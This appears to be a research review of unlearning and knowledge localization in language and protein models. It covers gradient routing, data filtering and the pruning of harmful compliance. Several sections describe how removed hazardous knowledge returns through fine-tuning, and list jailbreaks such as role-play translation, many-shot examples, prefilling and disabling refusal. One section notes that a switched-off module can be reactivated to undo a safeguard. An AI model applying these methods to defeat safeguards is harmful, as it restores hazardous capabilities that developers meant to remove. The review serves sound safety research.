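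The oracle was compared with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that can change any weight, and with two methods that choose where to edit. MemFlex chooses modules by their gradients, and AlphaEdit edits layers that earlier work had identified by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. A precision score measures how well the size or direction of the changes distinguishes the weights that store the knowledge from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The oracle scored about 0.91, and the other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52.

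In the attack, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on data about invented people whom the models had memorized but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked about each of 100 forgotten people up to 200 times and counted how many had their data leaked at least once. For email addresses, the oracle leaked least. The model unlearned with SimNPO leaked more, and those unlearned with MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked the addresses of much of the forget set.

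Incomplete forgetting could explain at least some of the oracle's advantage on email addresses. Before the attack, the 1-billion-parameter model still got 17.7% of the tokens in the forgotten addresses correct after SimNPO, compared with 1.6% after the oracle. On phone and license numbers, SimNPO had brought this figure below 2%, and despite its near-chance precision, it resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. The advantage on email addresses is therefore uncertain evidence that location matters for recovery, which it might do even though it made no difference to separability in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

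The experiment also lacks a control that Lee and colleagues used, which applied the same unlearning objective to an equally large set of wrong weights. Without it, one can't tell how much of the oracle's robustness comes from location rather than from gradient difference or from changing few weights. The attack was also light, because it followed the original instruction-tuning procedure, which trains small adapters in the last two layers, where none of the planted data was held. Full fine-tuning might have recovered more.

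### Networks whose knowledge is visible in the weights

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks that learn whether a logical formula is true. A typical formula begins

(x_6 and x_15 and x_11 and x_10) or (x_9 and x_3 and x_0 and x_7) or ...

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if any clause is true. After training, certain neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of one clause, or sometimes several, while other neurons suppress false positives. The clauses are localized in neurons, and one can see from the weights whether a clause is still there.

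Kodama and colleagues erased clauses with task vectors, distillation, or gradient ascent on the clause. For task vectors, they fine-tuned a copy of the network on the clause and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original. For distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data that left out the clause. They tuned each method until a test network no longer recognized the erased clause but still recognized the others.

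They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 steps on the erased clause, all clauses, or only the other clauses. They counted a clause as recovered when the network recognized 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of steps among the networks that recovered the clause and, in brackets, the share that did not.

| Erasure method | Clauses share inputs | Trained on erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses |
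|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% failed) |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | 6 | 8 | 25 (17% failed) |
| Task vector | No | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Task vector | Yes | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Distillation | No | 17 | All failed | All failed |
| Distillation | Yes | 14 | All failed | 59 (94% failed) |

The distilled networks are close to a control that was never taught the erased clause, since their training data left it out. They still learned it in 14 to 17 steps when trained on it directly, so the other two columns are more informative. Networks erased with gradient ascent or task vectors recovered the missing clause within 10 steps of training on all clauses, while no distilled network recovered it within 60.

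The weights explain much of this. Kodama and colleagues compared the weights for each clause before and after erasure, using a distance that is 0 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The distance was about 1 after distillation but at most 0.017 after gradient ascent or task vectors, so those two methods had barely altered the stored clauses. The distance doesn't detect a uniform shrinking of the weights, but shrinking would also leave a pattern that training could quickly strengthen.

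The networks all started with the same kind of localized clauses, yet some recovered the erased clause in five steps and others had not recovered it after 60. The amount of the original encoding that survived predicted recovery better than localization did. When clauses shared inputs, training on the others restored the erased one faster and more often, as expected from the tangent kernel. Clauses without shared inputs can still share neurons and the output layer, so training on one can affect another.

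The recovery measure counts only how often the network outputs yes when the erased clause is true, so a network that had become more likely to output yes to everything would also seem to have recovered. The distilled networks had the same fine-tuning and mostly failed to recover, so this bias probably doesn't fully explain the recovery, but Kodama and colleagues don't report false alarms alongside the recovery times.

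They also asked whether recovery reverses the erasure or finds a new solution. For each clause and neuron, they split the weight change during fine-tuning into a part parallel to the erasure's change and a part perpendicular to it. After erasure with task vectors, the parallel part averaged 91% to 100% of the total change. For a random change to a clause of four to eight inputs, it would average roughly 30% to 40%.

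Kodama and colleagues take this as evidence of directed reversal. That is plausible, but the measure ignores sign, so moving further in the direction of the erasure would score just as high. The inputs within a clause are also largely interchangeable, so almost any training tends to move their weights together. The fractions were nearly as high for clauses that nobody had tried to erase. The return of erased clauses after training on other clauses is better evidence that something survived the erasure.

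### How long the suppression lasts

In the grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues, the researchers know exactly what the model should have learned and at which level of the grammar each rule works, but nobody knows which weights hold a rule. The grammar builds each sequence as a tree. A root symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on through four levels to 16 visible tokens. Level 1 contains the rules that produce neighboring tokens, and level 4 contains those that join the two halves of the sequence.

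Higher levels take much longer to learn. With six expansions per symbol, the scaling law that fits pretraining predicts that level 2 takes 36 times as long to learn as level 1, and that each further level takes six times as long as the one below it.

Luo and colleagues measured relearning in a 12.6-million-parameter transformer. They saved copies at many points while fine-tuning suppressed three of the six expansions, then trained each copy on the full grammar again. They counted relearning as complete when the suppressed expansions made up 45% of those the model produced at a given level, compared with 50% in the full grammar. They also measured how long an untrained network with the same architecture took to learn the rules. They ran this test with one random seed and show the step counts only in a graph, so the table gives comparisons rather than exact times.

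| Rule level | Predicted cost from scratch, with level 1 as 1 | Relearning after suppression, with representations intact | Relearning after the longest fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighboring tokens) | 1 | Slower than from scratch | Slower than from scratch |
| 2 | 36 | Faster | Slower than from scratch |
| 3 | 216 | Faster, by a larger factor | Slower than from scratch |
| 4 (root) | 1,296 | Faster, by the largest factor | Still faster |

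The surviving representations save the most time where they would take longest to rebuild. Level 1 is an exception because a new network learns its rules within very few steps, whereas a fine-tuned one must first undo the low probability that fine-tuning gave them. A model can therefore relearn something more slowly than a never-taught control even though its representations are intact, so slow recovery alone does not prove erasure, even with a control.

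Relearning times also began to rise before the representations had degraded. Continued fine-tuning made the deleted expansions even less probable, which took more steps to reverse. Longer suppressive fine-tuning therefore slows recovery first by deepening the suppression and later by degrading the representations.

Luo and colleagues found that two standard forms of regularization can change how long a model's representations of deleted rules last during fine-tuning, with almost no effect on how quickly it stops producing the deleted expansions. A strong enough pull toward the pretrained weights preserved the representations throughout fine-tuning, while weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, destroyed them sooner. The model's outputs therefore did not indicate how much of the representations remained.

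The bilingual model, which has about 34 million parameters, was compared with a never-taught control that had only ever seen English. After 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning, the bilingual model regained French almost immediately. From 1,000 steps onward, it took almost as long to relearn French as the control took to learn it. The control still learned French faster than an untrained model, presumably because the two languages share structure. Comparing the bilingual model only with an untrained one would have made some of this general advantage look like surviving French.

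Speech models can be used to test where a lost ability survives in a network. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. After 4,000 updates, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about what the model scored when given shuffled audio representations. Traces of the first language still remained, mostly in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers.

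These models relearned their lost language 14% faster than models without early exposure. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned the language, a significant part of the advantage went away, though they write in their abstract that it disappeared. The speedup is modest, but replacing the layers directly tests whether surviving parts of the network speed up relearning. It also shows that it is useful to locate what remains after a behavior is gone.

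### Regeneration after ablation

Functional regeneration is the return of a function through retraining after researchers have ablated the part that seemed to support it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses "self-repair" for a different effect, in which other components compensate for a missing one immediately, without training.

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) removed and retrained a behavior in DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) ten times in succession to test whether it would regenerate. The behavior was a narrow form of deception, giving a false answer when the prompt asks for one. Kapelko used GPT-4 to write 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements.

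Unlike the planted facts, the location of this behavior was only an estimate. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time, on the feedforward blocks of layers 2 and 3. Each feature then received a deception score:

score = (largest activation on deceptive statements) / (average activation on truthful statements + ε),

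where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, with a limit on how much damage this could do to general performance. Five epochs of fine-tuning on the deceptive statements followed.

In each of the ten cycles, the score fell sharply after ablation, then returned to its earlier level within a few epochs and often exceeded it. Meanwhile, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed and entangled with general language ability.

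The experiment can't support that conclusion. A behavior that depended on a single weight would also come back if training could rebuild it from the remaining inputs, as in the illustration with 100 inputs. The fine-tuning also trained the model directly on the behavior, and no comparison model received the same fine-tuning without the ablation. Some of the recovery may therefore be new learning.

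The deception score is also a problem because it measures how strongly features respond to deceptive text, not how often the model gives false answers. Kapelko acknowledges that the experiment has no control in which random features are removed. The rise in perplexity does not show that deception shares mechanisms with general language ability. Most of the rise occurred during fine-tuning, and repeated training on a thousand deceptive statements could harm a small model's language ability without any ablation.

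Two problems that Kapelko ran into are more informative. At first, the procedure blocked the same features in every cycle, and perplexity jumped to as much as 120 after the first round of fine-tuning because the activations had changed so much that the old features no longer described them properly. Later, the function sometimes moved back onto features that Kapelko had already removed, which made the score misleadingly low until the calculation excluded those features. A map of where a behavior sits can therefore become outdated during the training that restores the behavior.

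Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found something similar in much larger models, of up to 32 billion parameters, which they trained to stop using or expressing chosen concepts. When training could adjust the model to lower a detector's score directly, the original detector became much less reliable, but in most settings a newly fitted linear detector could still find the concept. This suggests that researchers should locate a behavior again after further training rather than rely on the old location, although the experiment was not a relearning attack.

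### How far these results carry over

A small model is enough to refute a general claim. Kodama and colleagues' networks show that localized knowledge can survive an apparently successful removal, and Lee and colleagues show that unlearning can suppress an answer without changing the weights that store it. Such experiments can't show how often either happens in large models trained on ordinary text.

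The way the planted facts were trained limits these experiments more than model size does. Lee and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they planted the facts by fine-tuning a restricted set of weights. If Deeb and Roger are right that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, facts learned in pretraining may behave differently. The *LACUNA* models were trained on text about invented people mixed with billions of tokens of ordinary text, which is closer to pretraining. But the researchers kept the forget set and the retain set in separate weights, which makes a clean edit easier than if the two sets shared weights.

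Planted facts are also much less localized than some natural behaviors. Neither *LACUNA* model memorized the personal data well enough to use when only 1% or 2% of the weights were available, and the smallest share tested that worked was 5%. For harmful compliance, Orgad and colleagues needed to prune only about 0.001% of the weights. One likely reason is that the planted weights have to store many separate facts, whereas a tiny set of weights may control whether a model uses abilities stored elsewhere. Deleting that tiny set would leave much more behind than deleting the facts themselves. Evidence from gradient routing is consistent with this. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained with gradient routing took 350 steps to relearn a topic, the same as a model trained on filtered data, compared with 50 after RMU.

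Direct evidence on scale is limited. In *LACUNA*, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked much less than the smaller one, but the paper does not determine whether larger models are harder to attack or the attack was too weak at that size. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two open coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use only one formatting style. They found the same gap between fast suppression and slow loss of representations only in some cases, and did not test how quickly the old formatting would return.

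## Models trained to keep hazardous knowledge in one place

Researchers planted facts in chosen weights for experiments, but a developer could use the same technique as a safeguard. During pretraining, the developer would steer hazardous knowledge into weights reserved for it, then delete those weights before releasing the model, without having to find where the knowledge was stored. Such models also offer a better test of whether localization affects recovery, because researchers can compare them with models whose training data never included the hazardous text.

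### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to do this by changing how a network learns from each example. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss L to calculate how much each part of the network contributed to it. If v is the output of one part, and u stands for each later part that uses it, then

∂L/∂v = sum over all u of (∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v).

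Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α that the developer chooses for that kind of example:

∂L/∂v = sum over all u of (α · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v).

If α is 1 everywhere, training proceeds as usual. If α is 0 on a connection, no gradient from the example passes back through that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction.

To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues first add neurons to some feedforward blocks. They then train the model from scratch. On selected words in the unwanted text, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those blocks, sometimes below zero. Finally, they delete the added neurons and fine-tune briefly on other text to repair the damage.

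A developer who could label all the hazardous text could leave it out of training. Gradient routing can help when the labels miss some of it, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labeled examples builds features in the reserved neurons, and those features also help predict unlabeled text on the same topic. This reduces the error on the unlabeled text, so there is less pressure for other neurons to learn the topic. The illustration with 100 inputs behaves similarly because each weight's update is proportional to the remaining error.

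In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single activation dimension of a 303-million-parameter model. The words most closely aligned with that dimension afterwards included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas".

One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more than data filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 forget stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories. Another method, DEMix, sent labeled forget stories through one module and everything else, including unlabeled forget stories, through another. Deleting the first module removed nothing unless every forget story had a label. This fits the absorption account,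 because reserved neurons can't absorb examples that never pass through them.

With complete labels, filtering the training data was the most robust to retraining. Gradient routing did no better than RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage gradient routing had caused. They had used it to confine the topic to known neurons during training and then deleted those neurons, but retraining restored the topic about as easily as it did after RMU.

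### The virology test

Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general web text. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two passages from the WMDP biology forget set and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other passages from that set. The table shows how far the loss remained above its value before deletion.

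| Text | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, not counting the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The second row shows that the model had not merely stopped predicting the 20 tokens. But deletion alone harmed performance on general text slightly more than on hazardous text, so all the evidence of selective removal comes from the retraining.

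The model regained its general ability by training on many different passages, but the hazardous text in its retraining data was two passages, repeated over and over. A reader pointed out that this makes it hard to conclude that virology was harder to relearn. The researchers agreed and reran the experiment using the model's original training mixture, which contains some of the hazardous text. They did this 12 times with different data. The loss on general text returned almost to its earlier value, while the loss on hazardous text stayed about 0.1 higher.

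The effect persisted in a fairer test, at a little over half its original size. Even that may be an overestimate, since a general training mixture probably still gives a model more practice on ordinary text than on virology. The experiment also lacks a control model that was never taught the hazardous knowledge.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering*, published in December 2025 by a group that included two of the same researchers, presented a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. The original method blocks gradients at the activations, which also changes the updates that earlier layers receive. It also does not stop hazardous text from altering some weights outside the reserved part, such as those that carry the neurons' output back to the rest of the network. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the gradients normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero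 just before the weights change.

The main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. In every layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons. They divided the articles into three groups.

| Article | Reserved weights when the model reads it | Weights it may change |
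|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Active | Only the reserved weights |
| Labeled as safe | Set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabeled | Active | All weights |

Safe articles train the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, because the researchers permanently set those weights to zero in the final step. They then add a small correction to each token's probability so that a few extremely low probabilities don't inflate the measured loss.

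The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and the researchers added no artificial errors. They assigned each article only its highest-scoring topic, so an article about medicine could contain a lot of biology without being labeled as biology. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers labeled 10% of the remaining articles as safe and left the rest unlabeled.

### Where the unlabeled examples go

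To measure absorption directly, the researchers trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove.

The researchers first took a model trained with all the Spanish text labeled and measured how much each language changed its weights, relative to the size of the weights. They turned masking off for this test, as it would be for unlabeled text. Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than English did, while both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, English slightly more. What the model learns from unlabeled Spanish should therefore tend to go into the reserved weights, but the update sizes don't show that it would stay out of the other weights.

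The researchers also measured leakage by deliberately leaving part of the Spanish text unlabeled during training, then comparing the model after deletion with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one case, the routed model had seen 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

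These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The researchers left out the probability correction when they measured leakage, so some of the apparent loss of Spanish may be a superficial effect of deleting weights. Spanish is also much easier to distinguish from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

### What it costs and how long it lasts

The researchers measure each method's compute penalty, which is how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Selective Gradient Masking had a penalty of 5% on general topics (the paper also gives 6%) and 38% on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry. On those subjects, the penalty was 7% for a weak filter that removed only biology articles and 67% for a strict filter that also removed the related subjects. Both filters slightly improved performance on general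 topics because the freed compute was used to train on other articles.

For the relearning attack, the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights on a mixture of half biology text and half other text. They counted the steps until its loss on biology text matched that of a model trained on everything.

| Removal method | Steps to recovery | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
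| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The attacker needed about two thirds as much biology text as the original model had learned from, which is close to teaching the subject again. After RMU, the attacker needed about a tenth.

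The routed model might have relearned biology slowly because it was weaker in general. To check this, the researchers also attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to be no better at general topics than the routed model. The routed model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. But the routed model's loss on biology fell faster at first, and the researchers suspect that they had removed some of the biology only superficially. The rest came back as slowly as if the model had never learned it.

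### Models that never learned the material

We should not expect deleting knowledge to protect a model better than never teaching it, so the durability of data filtering is an important standard for these methods.

Early results for language models were encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models pretrained without text on dual-use biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing material, and showed no loss of general ability. The University of Oxford described the fine-tuning as training on up to 25,000 papers, and the method as over ten times more effective than earlier ones.

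Those numbers are less reassuring given the estimated cost of an attack. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 10 hours on a modern AI chip and cost around $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to use it, which may be a greater obstacle than the cost.

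A study led by the UK AI Security Institute looked at models that predict protein sequences instead of text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Some were pretrained on all the available proteins and others without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The difference grew with model size.

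Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then brought the filtered models to the level of unfiltered models of the same size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations), which would cost at most $79. The fine-tuning used less than half a percent as much compute as pretraining, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

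The experiment measures how well models predict viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm, and it covers one family of models with a single training run each. One strength is that it compares them with unfiltered models. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, had earlier fine-tuned the genome model Evo 2 on viruses filtered out of its training data. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, fine-tuning improved some of its abilities, but nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter.

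A model can also have features that help it learn a subject that was filtered out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning could rapidly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and that simple linear probes could sometimes extract dual-use signals from a model's existing representations. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, and this alone closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

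Evidence on whether larger models are harder to attack is mixed, partly because researchers measure the effort differently. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters without medical text, their stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning as a share of pretraining tokens. However, they trained all their models on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data. In both studies, filtering left a bigger gap in larger models.

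### Localization or complete removal

Selective Gradient Masking confined biology to a small set of weights, deleted them, and found that recovery was slow. This isn't strong evidence that localization makes removal last, because much of the slow recovery may come from preventing the model from learning biology in the first place. Before the deletion, the model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model would after 15% of the training compute, and deleting the reserved weights reduced this to about 1%. The reserved part was probably too small, and the masking too strict, for the model to learn the subject properly.

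A looser version, with more reserved neurons and some shared weights, learned biology much better. Before deletion, its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute, and after deletion, that of one trained with 12%. The fine-tuning attacks used the stricter version, so they don't show whether biology would take as long to restore in the looser one.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) come closer to the needed test because their models do learn the material. They add four small modules to each feedforward block of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from one of these fields always updates that field's module and has a 50% chance of also updating the shared weights. With a module switched on, the model does about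 as well in that field as a model trained on filtered data that still included the field. Removing the module lowers its performance to about that of a model that never saw the field.

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the missing field. Their method resisted this fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did, while a conventional unlearning method was mostly reversed. But the attack was light, amounting to a little over 1% of the text that the model had originally seen in each field. A heavier attack might have shown a difference between their method and data filtering.

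They also put the hazardous knowledge in adapters, small sets of added weights, on top of a frozen model that had never seen it. Removing the adapters leaves a model that was never taught the knowledge, and this model resisted fine-tuning about as well as the one with the routed modules. All three approaches resisted fine-tuning about equally well, so there is no sign here that localization gives extra protection beyond removing the knowledge.

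Localization provides no protection while the module is still in the model. Roland and colleagues could restore knowledge of a field to its full level without any training, by turning the strength of its module from zero to one. The knowledge is in the same place whether someone deletes the module or only switches it off, but recovery requires fine-tuning only after deletion. An attacker who receives a file that includes the inactive module can therefore undo the safeguard immediately.

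Rathi and Radford studied the opposite case, varying how much the model learned without trying to localize any of it. They compared RMU with filters that removed whole medical documents and filters that worked on individual tokens. Some token filters let the model read medical tokens as context without learning to predict them, and others hid the tokens altogether. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, recovery took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, three times as many after token filtering that let the model read medical tokens, and 13 times as many after token filtering that hid them. Recovery took longer the less medicine the model had been able to learn. The RMU model started with by far the highest loss on medical text, but that loss fell almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

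The same results are a reason for caution about the sevenfold difference between RMU and Selective Gradient Masking. Document filtering lasted 1.5 times as long as RMU in one study and about seven times as long in the other, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on the models, the topic and the attack.

Localization does seem to help indirectly, by making removal more thorough when some labels are missing. Roland and colleagues repeated their experiment with only half of the training data labeled. After removal, the filtered model performed as well in the hazardous fields as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, because it had learned from all the unlabeled text. The adapter model reached the same level. The model with routed modules was equivalent to an ordinary model only 60% of the way through, presumably because the modules had absorbed some of the unlabeled text.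 This is a clear gain, but a lot of hazardous knowledge remained in the shared weights, and these results are from before any fine-tuning attack.

To separate the effect of localization from that of complete removal, researchers would need to vary one while holding the other constant. They could train one model with routed modules, delete different fractions of a module, and attack each version along with a control of the same final size that was never taught the knowledge. If recovery depends on the remaining machinery, it should be faster when more of the module survives. They could then compare a routed model with an ordinary model after removing the same knowledge equally thoroughly from both. This comparison is difficult because nobody has a reliable way to remove distributed knowledge that completely from an ordinary model. Training a freshly initialized model to imitate an ordinary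 model after unlearning, as Kodama and colleagues did with small networks, might come closest.

The evidence is also limited by model size. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, and their modules still gave results close to those of data filtering, although they ran the largest sizes only once. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. In those experiments, the reserved weights are in adapters on a frozen pretrained model, so deleting the adapters can remove only what the model learned during fine-tuning and would leave any hazardous knowledge from pretraining in place.

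## Refusal and harmful compliance: located, removed and retrained

Developers train ordinary chat models to refuse harmful requests, but they don't choose which weights will hold a behavior. This training gives researchers two behaviors to locate, refusal and the harmful compliance that occurs when someone gets past it. Attackers remove refusal, which defenders then try to restore. Some researchers have also removed much of a model's ability to comply and then tested whether fine-tuning brings it back. Researchers can therefore use both behaviors to test whether location predicts recovery.

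### Which weights to prune

Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. To find the weights behind harmful compliance, they collected answers to 412 harmful requests from a copy of each model that no longer refused. They averaged the attribution score W × ∂L/∂W over these answers and pruned only weights with negative scores, which help produce the answers. Earlier pruning methods used the score's absolute value, which doesn't distinguish these weights from those that work against the answers, even though removing the two kinds has opposite effects.

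For ordinary abilities they did use the absolute value, computed on 412 harmless instructions, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction is worth keeping. The set they pruned is

S(p, q) = S_harm(q) − S_benign(p),

where S_harm(q) is the fraction q of weights that contribute most to harmful answers and S_benign(p) is the fraction p that matter most for ordinary tasks. The minus sign means that any weight in both sets stays in the model. They chose p and q on separate validation requests.

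For Llama, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. The pruned set was at most about 0.001% of the model, or some 80,000 weights, so the subtraction must have spared roughly three quarters of the weights that matter most for harmful answers. Those weights evidently matter for harmless answers too, and because they remain after pruning, fine-tuning can use them.

### What pruning removes

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on new harmful requests, using several kinds of jailbreak (ways of getting around refusal). StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier, scored each answer from 0 for a refusal or a harmless answer to 1 for full and specific compliance. The table gives average scores before and after pruning for three of the jailbreaks.

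| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus a role-play instruction | 0.238 to 0.001 | 0.150 to 0.001 | 0.337 to 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 to 0.239 | 0.286 to 0.021 | 0.240 to 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 to 0.036 | 0.204 to 0.083 | 0.224 to 0.153 |

Pruning greatly weakened harmful compliance but didn't eliminate it. The hardest test combined two attacks, disabling refusal and writing the start of the model's answer (prefilling). In that test, pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

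The last row of the table shows that some compliance with harmful requests returned after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, even though these taught the models nothing about complying with such requests. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered the most, with a score about two thirds of the unpruned model's. It is also one of the models in which pruning did the least damage to other abilities. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, but in these models, easier removal of the behavior did not mean greater resistance to recovery.

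Pruning reduced other abilities only slightly on most benchmarks. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and the smaller Qwen model's from 69% to 65%. Instruction following declined most, apparently because the pruned models refuse too often. Llama refused 2.3% of harmless questions about financial advice before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models usually still answered, but often apologized first.

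Pruning also left most of the models' understanding of harm intact. When refusal was bypassed, Llama could still explain why a request was harmful, scoring 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before pruning. However, it labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

To check that the choice of weights mattered, Orgad and colleagues pruned random sets of weights with similar magnitudes and the same number in each part of the model as the original set. This changed neither harm scores nor other abilities. When they spared the top-scoring weights and pruned the next group in the ranking, harm scores fell, but by less than when they pruned the top group. The effect fades gradually down the ranking, so the top-scoring weights are only the most important part of a larger set.

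Different kinds of harmful compliance share many of these weights. Orgad and colleagues scored weights on requests for malware alone, after excluding any request that also involved the category they planned to test. Pruning the weights they found this way substantially reduced compliance with requests for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with one another but hardly at all with the weights behind trivia answers.

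### Aligned and pretrained models

Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse and to prefer safe answers, makes harmful compliance separable. To test this, they pruned models from before and after alignment at many settings. The table shows the largest reduction in harm score among settings that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than five percentage points. For the right-hand column, they also disabled refusal, so pruning could not lower the score just by making the model refuse more.

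| Model | Answer prefilled | Refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 47.5% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 93.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B, aligned | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B, trained on instructions only | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained | 37.1% | Not tested |
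| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The OLMo models are successive checkpoints of one training run. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mostly by strengthening refusal, and much of the benefit disappeared once refusal was disabled. After preference training, which teaches the model to favor the better of two answers, pruning also impaired the model's ability to comply with harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first installs refusal and later concentrates harmful compliance in fewer, more separable weights, a process they call mechanistic compression.

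Llama, Mistral and OLMo fit this account better than Qwen does. The pretrained Qwen model was almost as separable as the aligned one. It already refused 48% of the requests, so its pretraining data may have included examples of refusal. A late pretraining checkpoint of OLMo, before any alignment, reached 70.4% with the answer prefilled. Aligned models have also had more training, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of alignment.

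Model size also affects separability. Among aligned Qwen models, harmful compliance was not separable at 1.5 billion parameters, was separable with a significant trade-off at 7 billion, and was most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Separability therefore depends on the model and its training, and is not a fixed property of a behavior. But the harmful fine-tuning test covered only the three aligned models, so nobody knows whether compliance returns faster in less separable models.

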